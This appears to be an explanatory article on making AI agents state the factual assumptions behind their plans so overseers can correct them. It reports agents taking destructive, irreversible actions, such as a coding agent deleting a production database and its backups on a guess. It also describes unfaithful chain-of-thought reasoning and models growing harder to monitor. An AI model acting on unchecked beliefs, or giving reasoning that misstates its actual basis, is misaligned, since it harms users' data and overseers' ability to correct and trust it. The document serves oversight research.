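# Exposing an AI agent's working assumptions to human correction before it acts

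## Working assumptions, goals and the case for correcting them early

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. Most current agents consist of a language model and a harness, the software around the model that supplies its context and runs its tool calls. Such an agent can pursue exactly the goal its user gave it and still do harm because it has a fact wrong. Some designs try to prevent this by having the agent state the factual assumptions behind its plan so that a person can correct them before it acts.

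Suppose a user tells an agent to free some storage space on a server. The agent finds a large folder named "archive" and plans to delete it, believing that a backup exists, but there is none. The agent's goal is right, and its reasoning is reasonable, since deleting the folder would make sense if there were a backup. Only the belief is false, and the user could change the plan by saying "we never made a copy of that."

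### Beliefs, goals and plans

Here, a belief is whatever in the agent represents how things are and guides its actions. A goal represents how things are to become. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* calls this a difference in "direction of fit": a belief is true only if it matches the world as it already is, while a desire is satisfied only if the world comes to match it. So the agent's belief about the backup should change if it doesn't match the actual state of the server, but when the goal is to have room on a full disk, the disk should change to match the goal. A plan is the course of action the agent has chosen to reach its goal, given its beliefs. These definitions leave open whether language models have beliefs in any richer sense.

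A working assumption is a proposition that a plan treats as true although the request does not state it and the agent has not confirmed it. For example, an agent might plan to delete archive because it assumes a backup exists. This would not be a working assumption if the user had written "archive has a backup, delete it if you like", or if the agent had found a recent entry in the backup log, which would confirm the backup by ordinary standards. The belief might still be false in either case (the log might record a job that wrote an empty file), but the agent would not have supplied it on its own.

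Even a plan this small has many working assumptions, such as that no running program reads from the folder, that the user has the right to delete it, and that the reported folder size is accurate. Most of them do not matter. A load-bearing assumption is a working assumption that, if false, would change which plan is best. Deleting the folder is probably still the best plan if it is a tenth smaller than the agent thought. But if there is no backup, another plan is better, such as compressing the folder or making a copy first.

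The standard technical framework behind this vocabulary is the belief-desire-intention model. It owes much to the philosopher Michael Bratman (1987), who treated intentions as elements of partial plans of action. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, turned the model into a software architecture with separate components for beliefs (information about the environment), desires (objectives and their priorities) and intentions (the currently chosen course of action). Their main application was an air-traffic management system then being tested at Sydney airport. The system had to store beliefs because no single observation reveals the whole situation. Wind readings, for example, arrive only from some aircraft, at some places and times, so the system has to act on an estimate. It also had to store intentions, because reconsidering everything at each step takes too much computation, while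 never reconsidering leaves the system following an outdated plan. Rao and Georgeff also note that some assumptions, such as those about the accuracy of sensors, may be implicit in the implementation and fail in practice. Even an agent with a belief store can therefore have working assumptions outside it. A typical language-model agent has no single store of this kind. Whatever it "believes" about the backup is spread over the model's weights and the text in its context, so there may be no entry to look up and change.

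### Correcting a belief and correcting a goal

The overseer is the person entitled to correct the agent, whether that is the user, the operator who deploys it or the developer who built it. Belief-level correction changes what the agent takes to be true but leaves its goal unchanged. For example, if the user tells an agent planning a deletion that no backup exists, the agent looks for another way to free space. Goal-level corrigibility, which AI safety researchers have also tried to define formally, is an agent's readiness to let authorised people change its goal, override it or shut it down. A corrigible agent would abandon the deletion when told to stop, whatever it believed about the backup.

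These corrections require different things of the overseer. To stop the agent, the overseer needs authority and some unease about what it is doing, but does not need to know what is wrong. To correct the belief, the overseer must know the fact and also know that the plan depends on it, which the overseer often will not know unless the agent exposes the assumption. However, an order to stop leaves the false belief in place, and an agent with a memory may return to the same folder next week. Correcting a belief also does not fix a bad goal. If an agent aimed to destroy the user's records, learning that the backup was missing would help it do so.

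Rao and Georgeff's account of commitment contains a rough precursor of the distinction. Their "blindly committed" agent rejects any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its commitments. A "single-minded" agent drops a commitment when its beliefs change, and an "open-minded" one does so when either its beliefs or its desires change. A single-minded agent could accept the news about the backup. The parallel ends there, because the scheme covers when an agent drops an intention but does not address who is entitled to change its desires.

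Beliefs about what the user wants are a borderline case between assumptions and goals. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that mistakes a business trip for a holiday and books scenic flights with several layovers and a resort far from the meeting. "The user wants a holiday" is a belief that can be true or false, yet correcting it changes what the agent is trying to bring about. The clearest way to classify such a correction is to ask whether the agent's standing goal stays fixed. If that goal is to do what the user wants, telling the agent that this is a business trip corrects a belief, and a new subordinate goal follows. If the agent would keep planning a holiday after learning the truth, the fault was in its goal.

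The opposite confusion is also possible. In another of their examples, a shopping agent buys a part that looks overpriced because it has information that the cheaper one is incompatible. To a user without that information, the agent appears to have the wrong priorities, and it has in fact neglected the user's budget. If the agent states its premise, the user can separate the disagreement about compatibility from the one about money.

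### Two older lines of work

The idea of exposing assumptions for correction draws on the study of conversation and on strategic planning. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) describe common ground as the mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people need in order to do anything together. "Grounding" is the process by which people establish that they have understood each other well enough for current purposes, so the standard depends on what is at stake. One grounding technique closely resembles an agent stating an assumption. A speaker who is unsure of a name says it with a questioning intonation and pauses briefly. In one conversation they reproduce, a speaker mentions "a man called Annegra?", the listener answers "Yeah, Allegra", and the speaker continues with the right name.

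Brennan (1998), in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, applied the idea of grounding to people using machines. Her imaginary user, Don, tries to copy two files into a directory called "public", forgetting that he never created it. The system copies the first file to a new file named "public", then overwrites it with the second, and returns only a bare prompt each time. Don believes both files are in the directory and gets no evidence otherwise until he goes looking. Bansal and colleagues extend the framework to present-day agents, where the user and the agent need common ground about the goal and how the agent means to reach it. They use "common ground" operationally and do not suggest that agents understand things as people do.

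The idea of a load-bearing assumption comes from the planning tradition. RAND, an American research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army, whose long-range plans had rested on extrapolating trends. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) define an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organisation's current operations or plans. They deliberately left validity out of the definition, so "facts" that everyone accepts remain open to examination. They call an assumption "important" only if the organisation would have to do or plan something substantially different if it proved false, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. The assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective was important in this sense. Army planners' assumption that the Army would fight alongside other nations'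 forces was not, even though the Army had spent a great deal preparing to do so, because fighting alone on some occasion would leave its operations unchanged.

Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* replaced "important" with "load-bearing" and described such assumptions as those "upon which the success of the plan most heavily rests". The definition adopted above is closer to the 1993 test. Suppose the agent wrongly assumes that the server holds no large cache of temporary files. Deleting the archive would still free the space, so the plan's success does not rest on the assumption, but clearing the cache would have been better.

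Dewar pairs "load-bearing" with "vulnerable", meaning liable to be overturned by events. The other person's availability is load-bearing for any dinner for two, but it is much more vulnerable on a first date than on a spouse's birthday. For assumptions that are both, he recommends signposts (warning signs to watch for), shaping actions that help the assumption hold, and hedging actions that prepare for its failure. On the server, the agent can correspondingly check the backup log, make a backup now, or move the folder somewhere recoverable instead of deleting it. Correction from the overseer is therefore one of several remedies, and making the assumption true is sometimes the easiest.

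The Army study also gives a reason not to rely on the assumptions that planners write down unprompted. Dewar and colleagues listed 23 assumptions behind a proposed doctrine, 15 explicit and eight implicit. Among the examples they published, only implicit ones arguably counted as important, though that is their own judgement about a single document. The evidence that the method works also comes mostly from the experience of its practitioners, and Dewar concedes that prevented surprises are hard to count.

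### Four forms of exposure

The most direct form is a clarifying question, an explicit request to the overseer for missing information or permission, such as "Is there a backup of archive?" The overseer has to stop, know the answer or find it, and reply, while the agent waits. Questions suit underspecified requests, where information the agent needs to carry out the request as intended is missing or ambiguous. Bansal and colleagues imagine a user asking for top papers by "Peter Clark", a name that many researchers may share. The agent can ask which one the user means, or it can pick the one in the user's own field, which spares the user a question but creates a working assumption. An agent can also ask needlessly, as in their example of an email assistant that keeps requesting the tone and length its user has already specified.

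An agent can instead state the assumption and carry on unless someone objects: "I am assuming archive has a backup and will delete it in ten minutes." This is less work for the overseer, who only has to read the message and reply if it is wrong. But it treats silence as agreement, when silence may mean only that nobody read the message. Clark and Brennan observe that people in conversation look for positive evidence that the other person has understood, such as a nod or a relevant reply, rather than settling for the absence of complaints.

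An agent that submits a plan for approval does nothing until the overseer consents, which is safer in one respect, but the overseer has to infer the agent's premises from the steps. For example, the plan "Delete archive, then report the space freed" does not mention a backup. A user who knows that no backup existed yesterday might approve the plan, assuming that the agent has since made one. Writing each premise beside the step that depends on it removes most of this difficulty but makes the plan longer.

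The last form is an editable record of the agent's assumptions. Bansal and colleagues cite ChatGPT, which in 2024 displayed facts it had stored about a user and let the user delete them. Such a record is one kind of transparency display, an interface that shows an agent's intentions, reasoning, assumptions or expected results. This form requires the most initiative from the overseer, because nothing prompts them to open the record or indicates which entry is about to matter. However, one edit can correct every later plan that would have relied on the same false assumption.

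### From assumption to revised plan

Whatever the form, the first step is to extract the assumptions from the plan. The list's usefulness is limited by its faithfulness, the degree to which what an agent says about its reasoning matches what determines its actions. The agent or its harness then selects the few assumptions worth pursuing by weighing the value of information (the expected improvement in the outcome from learning something before choosing) against the effort of learning it. The agent can settle some of these without asking anyone, by reading the backup log or by plan verification, which tests before execution whether the steps are possible and meet stated requirements, given a description of the world. The rest go to the overseer, who may not spot the false one; a reviewer's catch rate is the share of false assumptions or wrong results that the reviewer notices. If the overseer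 replies that there is no backup, the agent has to give up the belief, the deletion, and any later step that depended on either, and then plan again.

Before the deletion, all this takes a short exchange and some replanning. Afterwards, the work needed to correct the mistake depends on what the agent can undo and how much it has since built on the mistake. Clark and Brennan describe the same pattern in conversation, where speakers repair faults as soon as they can because faults tend to snowball, and where some repairs are impossible.

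The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* describes a recent mishap similar to Don's, involving Google's Gemini CLI, a coding assistant that works through typed commands. According to the product manager Anuraag Gupta, the assistant's command to create a directory failed, but it proceeded as if the directory existed, and a series of move operations overwrote all but one of his files. Don had the same false belief, but his originals survived because he was copying files rather than moving them. Attempts to reverse the damage to Gupta's files reportedly failed.

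In April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, and the cloud provider's interface let a single call delete both without confirmation. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, a separate copy for testing, according to robotcentral's *AI agent goes rogue*. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent added that it "should have asked you first". A model's later account of its own action is weak evidence of what caused it, though this account fits the events.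 A confirmation prompt alone might not have been enough, because someone who also thought the volume held only staging data could well have clicked yes. A stated premise ("this volume contains staging data only") would have given that person something to check.

An agent doesn't need to settle every assumption before it starts. Some become apparent only during the work, and others are true when the agent plans but false by the time it acts. The correction needs to arrive before the agent takes a step it can't undo. If the agent can move the archive to another disk for a week instead of deleting it, it can free the same space and let the user answer the question about the backup when they have time.

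## Extracting the assumptions behind a plan

Before an agent can check an assumption or show it to the overseer, it has to find the assumption by reviewing its plan for what it relies on. This is easier to study in computer code than in most plans, because a program has to settle every detail that the request left open. For example, if the request doesn't specify what happens when a user types the wrong password, the code will still handle that case in some way.

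Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, built a system that lists such silent decisions in code written by a language model, links each one to the lines that carry it out, and rewrites those lines if the developer changes the decision. The main example is a login system. The prompt asks for a program that checks a user's credentials and returns a session token, the string that keeps a user logged in. A typical answer has fewer than a dozen lines and makes at least five choices that the prompt does not mention:

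- It hashes (scrambles) stored passwords with MD5, an old method that is no longer secure.
- Its tokens are plain random identifiers with no signature or expiry date.
- After three failed attempts it raises a bare exception, with no structured error message.
- It keeps sessions only in memory.
- It searches by going through a list from start to finish, which is slow when the list is long.

This code can pass its tests, and a developer would have to read it line by line to notice the MD5.

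### What counts as an assumption

Wu calls a proposition an implicit assumption if the prompt does not state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and at least one alternative would also satisfy the prompt but make the code behave differently on some input that the prompt allows. Using MD5 to hash passwords qualifies because bcrypt, a stronger method, would satisfy the same prompt but turn the same password into a different string. Variable names do not qualify, since changing them does not affect how the program behaves.

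The last condition is a weaker version of the test for a load-bearing assumption, since it requires only different behaviour, not a different best plan. Wu's other example is a function that finds two numbers in a list that add up to a target and returns their positions instead of the numbers themselves. Returning positions is an assumption under the definition, but whether it matters depends on what the rest of the program expects. Extraction therefore produces a list of candidates, most of which may not deserve attention.

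Many of Wu's assumptions are also decisions rather than beliefs. It is true that the code uses MD5, because the model wrote it that way, but the developer may dispute the premise that nothing in this project calls for a stronger method. The developer can overrule a design decision just by preferring another one. By contrast, "Archive has a backup" is true or false whatever the agent writes or the developer prefers. Some of Wu's assumptions are beliefs of this kind. For example, code that fails on an empty list relies on the rest of the program never supplying one.

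Wu sorts assumptions into six categories:

| Category | Example | Share of benchmark tasks with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation | A list supplied to the function is not empty | 86% |
| Data format | The token is a plain identifier | 75% |
| Error policy | Three failed attempts raise an exception | 81% |
| Persistence | Sessions exist only in memory | 4% |
| Performance | The program searches a list item by item | 76% |
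| Security | The program hashes passwords with MD5 | 3% |

Wu developed the categories by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, propose labels for 30 code samples, then correcting and regrouping the labels. Two developers who independently sorted 111 assumptions chose the same category 88% of the time. They disagreed most over the boundary between input validation and error policy, because a line of code that rejects bad input both enforces a condition on the caller and determines how a failure is reported.

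The percentages mostly reflect the choice of tasks, which were short, self-contained Python exercises. Security and persistence would presumably come up much more often for an agent with access to a company's servers. Such an agent would also need categories that the scheme lacks. The six categories do not cover the PocketOS agent's belief that a storage volume held only staging data, or the belief that archive has a backup. Both are about the state of the world outside the program. A list for agents that act on live systems would have to cover what exists, who depends on it and which steps the agent can undo.

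### From the prompt to revised code

Wu describes listing assumptions as part of code generation, but the published algorithm starts from a prompt and finished code. It sends both to a language model and instructs it to list every design decision in the code that the prompt does not require, with a realistic alternative to each. The model then writes each decision as an assumption record in a fixed format. A record contains an identifier, a category, a one-sentence description, the likely reason for the choice, the alternatives, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a severity of low, medium or high. For the login system, one record describes the use of MD5, with security as the category and bcrypt as an alternative.

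A separate step adds the relevant line numbers to the record. The system parses the code into a syntax tree, which represents how the parts of a program nest inside each other. It then searches for keywords from the record's description and alternatives in the kinds of code that suit the record's category, such as exception handlers for error policy. If a matching region is too long, the system narrows it to the lines that contain a keyword. This links the MD5 record to the function that hashes passwords.

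The developer sees the code with a coloured card for each assumption, and hovering over a card highlights its lines. In the example, the developer accepts four of the assumptions and changes MD5 to bcrypt. The system then gives the model the old and new descriptions and the linked lines, with five lines of context on either side, and pastes the model's rewritten version back into the program. If an assumption governs several regions, the system works backwards from the end of the file so that the earlier line numbers stay correct. Here the hashing code changes, while the code for sessions, storage and failed attempts stays the same.

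All of this happens after the model writes the code but before the developer accepts it. That timing works for programs because a draft does no harm until someone runs it. An agent about to delete a folder has no draft except its plan, and a plan leaves much more implicit. The choice of MD5 is visible in the code, but the only sign of the agent's belief about the backup is that its plan to delete archive has no step for making a copy.

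### How accurate the lists are

Wu tested the system on 180 programming tasks with 676 annotated assumptions. Wu took 150 of the tasks from two standard collections of short Python problems and wrote the other 30 to be ambiguous and to include more decisions about storage and security.

The main measure is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the listed assumptions that match one in the reference list, and recall is the share of the reference list that the system found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

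F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A system that lists one assumption in ten and is always right has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. Its F1 is 0.18, although the ordinary average would be 0.55. A system that lists everything imaginable also scores low, because its recall is high but its precision is low.

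Merging the lists from two openly available models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, gave the best result without GPT-4o, with a precision of 0.810, a recall of 0.823 and an F1 of 0.816. The merged list had 689 assumptions, of which roughly 557 matched, and it missed about 120 of the 676 it should have contained. A program that only collected design decisions from the code's comments had an F1 of 0.225.

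However, a match here required only the right category for the right task. In the function that finds two numbers, "it returns the first pair found" and "it returns an empty list if there is no pair" both count as error policy, so a system that listed one could get credit for the other. When Wu also required the description to refer to the same decision, F1 fell to 0.66. That stricter test is also approximate, because it uses an automatic comparison of sentence meanings that agreed with human judgement on 24 of 30 pairs. The merging rule keeps only one record per category for each task, so it would always drop one of the two error policy assumptions.

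The reference lists are a larger problem because GPT-4o drafted all of them, using the same instruction that the system uses for extraction. Two developers, one of them Wu, checked the 111 entries for the 30 new tasks and removed two as invalid, but nobody checked the other 567. GPT-4o's F1 of 0.884 is therefore hard to interpret, and the other models' scores measure how well they agree with GPT-4o. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of all of these and could probably extract more.

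Scores were lowest where mistakes are likely to be most serious. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 0.85 on performance decisions but only 0.67 on persistence and 0.50 on security. The persistence and security scores are rough because the benchmark has eight persistence assumptions and five security ones.

To test regeneration, Wu replaced the most severe assumption in each task with its first listed alternative. The system changed less of the code than other methods did. Its average edit distance, the number of character changes divided by the length of the longer version, was 0.244. The average was 0.306 when GPT-4o was given the whole program and asked to make the change, and 0.549 when the program was regenerated from scratch. But only 83.3% of the system's revised programs compiled, while all the programs from the other methods compiled.

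Most of the failures were cascading edits, where changing one assumption breaks the code that implements another. In the login system, the rule that a wrong password returns "False" was linked to part of the old hashing code. Switching to bcrypt removes that code, and if the rule isn't updated too, the function becomes inconsistent. Wu proposes rechecking all the links after each revision but has not tested this. The links were also often imprecise. With the default method, only 57% overlapped sufficiently with the lines that human reviewers had marked.

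Compiling also does not show that the revised program does what the developer wanted, and Wu did not test that. On these results, giving the model the whole program along with the corrected assumption looks like the better way to make the change. It edits slightly more code, and the revised programs always compiled. The records would still help show the developer what to correct. An agent faces the same difficulty when it has to carry a corrected belief through the later steps of a plan.

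### Asking what might matter and reporting what was decided

A clarifying question comes before the work and concerns something that might matter, such as how to store passwords, whereas an assumption record states what the model has decided. If the model would have chosen bcrypt anyway, the question wastes the developer's time, while the developer can approve the record at a glance. If the model chose MD5, the record shows a specific mistake that the developer might not have thought to rule out.

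Wu compared the two approaches on the 30 new tasks. Asking a model which questions it would raise before coding gave an F1 of 0.37 against the reference lists, compared with 0.59 for the two-part instruction. These scores are weak evidence of which approach is more useful to a developer. The questions were at a disadvantage because the lists contained decisions found in finished code, and GPT-4o had drafted them using the two-part instruction. Questions can also prevent work on the wrong thing, a benefit that F1 does not measure.

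The two approaches can be combined. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) describe a planning feature they built at Microsoft for an Excel agent. The agent asks questions first, and the user can skip any of them. It never repeats a question, but if it still needs the answer, it makes an assumption and shows it in the plan. Their imagined user, Khushi, wants a household budget. She answers questions about the time period and her sources of income but skips one about charts. When the plan arrives, she deletes an irrelevant category for debt payments and asks for a spending chart after all. She found it easier to react to a draft than to form an opinion about charts in advance.

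*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a different order, in which the review begins once an agent has read a plan it intends to carry out. If the agent finds an unresolved and consequential choice, it asks the user before doing any work that depends on it. Reading or discussing a plan alone does not trigger the review, so the agent does not interrupt a user who is still thinking aloud.

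### What agents' plan files contain

Many coding agents now have a plan mode, in which the agent can read files but not change the project while it writes a plan for the user to approve. Vendors often present this as a way to deal with assumptions. GitHub (2026) describes a tool that lets its Copilot agent ask questions and confirm assumptions about the scope of a feature. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* recommends using read-only tools to validate assumptions. JetBrains' *Plan Mode* invites users of its Junie agent to "push back on assumptions" before coding starts, which they can do only for assumptions they can see.

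Agents' plan formats rarely include a section for assumptions. Claude Code writes its plan to a file, and according to tool instructions reproduced by Ronacher (2025), the user sees that file when deciding whether to approve the plan. A sample plan from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, has headings for the files that change, the order of work, the risks, and the proof that the work succeeded. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source agent whose plans have seven sections: goal, context, files to modify, files to create, implementation steps, verification criteria, and risks.

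Assumptions can still appear under other headings. Under "Risks", Anthropic's sample plan includes a service's limit of 50 requests per second, which means the new panel must store results instead of fetching them each time. If the limit were 5,000, that storage might be unnecessary. The plan doesn't show whether the agent read the limit in the documentation, measured it or guessed. A reviewer correcting the agent's beliefs would need to know this more than almost anything else in the plan.

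In *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) looked at what plans contain in practice. They searched 36,710 software repositories on GitHub for plan files in the folders that Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini might use, and found 85 files in ten repositories. They sorted the sections of these files into nine categories. Implementation steps appeared in 54 files, files and locations in 46, and testing and validation in 40. None of the categories is for assumptions. The closest is "design constraints and decisions", in 21 files, which sets out boundaries that the agent should respect. "Project context", in 29 files, describes the current state of the system and its dependencies, so it probably contains many factual premises, but as background rather than as claims for someone to check. No plan had clarifying requirements as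 its main task.

The sample is narrow, since one repository supplied 66 of the 85 files and one person contributed 64 of those. Most developers probably never publish their plans. Abubakar and colleagues also built their categories from headings that recurred across repositories, so they could have overlooked an occasional section called "Assumptions", and any file might mention an assumption in passing. Still, the study suggests that agents and developers don't routinely give assumptions their own section.

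Adding one would be easy, but it would make plans longer when they need to be short. The files averaged 876 words. Kumar and colleagues limit their agent's plans to seven steps of one sentence each and leave out low-level details, so that people will read and edit them. An agent that followed those rules could show only a few assumptions, so it would have to choose them well.

### False alarms

A list of assumptions can include some that the agent never made. Wu's extractor sometimes listed a one-hour expiry for login tokens when the code had none. A developer who believed the list would think the program was safer than it was.

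Another kind of false alarm occurs when a system extracts a true assumption and then rejects it. Research on presuppositions, the things a question takes for granted, shows how serious this can be. For example, the question "In which year did Anne Frank give birth to Goethe?" presupposes that she did. A common method has a model extract a question's presuppositions, check each one, and then either answer the question or correct it. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) tested this and several other methods on questions with false presuppositions and on ordinary questions.

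On questions about cancer, with no documents to consult, Google's Gemini 3 Flash fully corrected 29% of false presuppositions when it answered directly and 57% when it extracted and checked them first. But extracting and checking also reduced the share of ordinary questions that it answered completely normally from 100% to 63%. It wrongly rejected 12% of the ordinary questions and answered another 20% with heavy, needless doubt. Gemini 3 Flash also graded the answers, a role in which it had matched human graders on other sets of questions.

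Checking the presuppositions was the weak point. When Wang and colleagues supplied correctly extracted presuppositions from the cancer questions, the model recognised 93% of the false ones but accepted only 38 of the 116 true ones. Given a list of 100 premises, 13 of them false, a checker with those error rates would flag 12 of the false ones and about 58 of the true ones. Web search did not help on these questions. Wang and colleagues attribute the errors to a tendency to reject whatever the model cannot prove. Their instructions may have made this worse by requiring a one-word answer of "true" or "false", which left no way to express uncertainty.

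Whether extracting and checking assumptions is worthwhile depends on how common false presuppositions are. Wang and colleagues examined 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found that about 13% had one. At that rate, Gemini's cancer scores would average 4.63 out of 5 for answering directly and 3.80 for extracting and checking. Extracting and checking would score higher only if more than about half of all questions had a false presupposition.

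That calculation treats a needless correction and a missed falsehood as equally bad. For an agent about to delete the only copy of something, missing a falsehood is far worse, so many more false alarms would be acceptable. Better instructions can also reduce false alarms. When Wang and colleagues automatically tuned the model's instructions on both kinds of question, the model fully corrected 50% of the false presuppositions and still answered 96% of the ordinary questions normally. Tuning on false presuppositions alone raised full corrections to 97% but cut normal answers to ordinary questions to 21%.

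An agent can avoid some of these errors by marking a premise "unconfirmed" when it lacks evidence and letting the overseer judge it. True premises then don't disrupt the work, though the overseer has more to read.

### Omissions

Missed assumptions are harder to count than false alarms, because someone has to know about an assumption to notice that it is missing. In Wu's benchmark, the two developers judged the entries that GPT-4o had proposed but did not add any, so other models lost no marks for missing an assumption that GPT-4o had also missed. True recall is therefore unknown, and probably lower than the published figures.

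The extractor misses some decisions because the code contains little sign of them. In one program that Wu examined, the line "users = {}" creates an empty table of users in memory. This reflects a decision not to save anything permanently, but the line does not mention storage, and the extractor missed it. The extraction instruction also asks the model to name a realistic alternative to each decision, so a model that cannot think of one has nothing to report. The smallest model tested, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, had a precision of 0.81, about the same as the larger models, but a recall of only 0.47. A short list of decisions with no obvious errors may therefore just mean that the model missed many others.

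Using a second model helps somewhat. Recall was 0.753 for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B alone, 0.732 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite alone, and 0.857 for their combined lists, with some loss of precision. However, models trained on similar data may well miss the same assumptions.

People have this trouble too. Microsoft (2025), in a piece promoting written specifications for software, imagines a team asked to build "notification preferences". The product manager pictures a separate switch for each channel, the backend engineer builds a single on/off switch, and the frontend developer expects the feature to follow the user's operating system settings. If they had listed their assumptions, each might well have left this one out, because they thought it was simply what the words meant. The difference comes out when someone writes down what the feature will do and the others read it.

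An agent could make the same mistake with the folder on the server. If it takes the name "archive" to mean that the folder holds copies of files stored elsewhere, it will not write "I am assuming there is a backup", because it does not treat this as an assumption. The user would have to notice from the plan that the agent is about to delete the only copy.

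## Whether the stated assumptions are the ones the agent uses

A list of assumptions helps an overseer correct an agent's plan only if the plan depends on those assumptions. A language model can write a plausible list for almost any plan, including one it chose for other reasons. Even if every entry is true, the list can misrepresent what led the agent to its plan.

### How a list can mislead

An agent may take the name "archive" to mean that copies exist elsewhere but leave that assumption off its list. If there are no copies, a user who correctly confirms every listed assumption and approves the plan will still lose the files.

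An agent can also invent an assumption after it has decided. Perhaps it picked the archive folder only because it was the largest, and added "nobody has opened it for a year" when it had to justify the choice. If the user replies that a colleague opened the folder yesterday, the agent may keep the plan and find another reason, because the plan never depended on that belief.

In other cases the agent states an assumption sincerely, meaning it would give the same answer however the user asked, but then does not act on it. For example, it writes "I have not confirmed the backup, so I will check the log before deleting anything", runs forty other commands, and deletes the folder without opening the log. Correcting the agent's belief would not help, because the belief was already right.

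### What written reasoning reveals

Most research on faithfulness concerns the chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works on a problem before answering. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes several ways this text can be unfaithful. It may justify an answer the model had already chosen, like the invented assumption above. The model may need to write something to reach its answer, even though the words do not describe the computation that produces the answer. Or the wording may carry information that an ordinary reader cannot see.

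Different tests detect these problems. A cue-based test adds something to the prompt that shifts the model's answer, then checks whether the reasoning mentions it. For example, a tester could move the archive folder to the top of the folder listing. If the agent becomes more likely to delete the folder because of the move but mentions only its age, the explanation is incomplete. Other tests alter part of the reasoning to see whether performance drops, or reword it without changing its apparent meaning.

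The results for current models are mixed. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic's audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, suggests that its reasoning is less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. No leading developer publishes results that cover all these kinds of unfaithfulness, and the developers' methods differ too much to compare their results directly.

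A related property is monitorability, which the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. This definition covers honest mistakes as well as misconduct. A model's written reasoning has been a valuable source of evidence for monitoring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reports that reading it can be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs.

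That advantage is now shrinking. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, partly because better pretraining lets them do more without writing anything down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a similar trend from tests of models before release. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of the relevant properties are weakening faster than they expected. According to an AISI figure reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best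 of about six minutes.

Choosing a folder to delete is much easier than a problem of that kind, so a strong model could choose a plan before it writes its first assumption. The list of assumptions might still be accurate, but the model would not have needed to write it to reach the decision.

Training may reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. It made reasoning and output more consistent in every setting they tried, including in models whose reasoning they had deliberately made harder to monitor. But an overseer also needs to know whether the stated reason affected the choice. "Archive is old, so I will delete it" tells the overseer what the agent will do, even if the folder's age had nothing to do with the decision.

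### From a stated belief to a decision

Poker can be used to study whether agents act on the beliefs they state, because a player's estimates imply a particular move under a simple rule. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Yufeng Wang (2026) had language models play Texas Hold'em. In one version, before making its move, each agent wrote down its equity (roughly, its chance of winning), the pot odds (the chance of winning at which paying to stay in breaks even), the rule it was using and its decision.

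The agents almost always made the move they had announced. The announced and actual moves differed in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Wang also shows that a poor measurement can easily exaggerate unfaithfulness. When a simple program guessed the decision from phrases in the reasoning, the apparent mismatch for Haiku was 26%, because the program often counted moves the agent had considered and rejected as its decision.

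The link between the agent's premises and its decision was weaker. In one hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. It restated the rule to raise if equity exceeded the pot odds by more than 0.05, but then called, a more cautious move, because of the hand's "marginal strength". Errors of this kind made up a third of Haiku's classifiable mistakes (218 of 653), and all but one were in the cautious direction. For DeepSeek-Reasoner the share was only 8%. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut these errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

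So an unstated preference for caution was overriding stated premises that were roughly correct, and correcting the equity figure would not have fixed these decisions. In a poker game this loses a few chips, and in many agents a bias towards caution would be welcome. But the same kind of override could also make an agent less cautious. For example, an agent could correctly note "backup unconfirmed" and still delete the folder because the disk was nearly full.

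Two other studies found similar gaps. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked agents' beliefs and preferred actions as they reasoned about moving through simple grid worlds. Changes in belief did not consistently explain changes in the preferred action, and some failures seemed to come from how the agents used information they already had. The written reasoning still affected what agents did, since they tended to follow reasoning that the experimenters had inserted from another decision. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models failed to act well on accurate beliefs even after stating them.

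### Whether agents carry out the plans they state

A plan may include a step, such as opening the backup log, to check an assumption. If the agent skips that step, the assumption stays unconfirmed.

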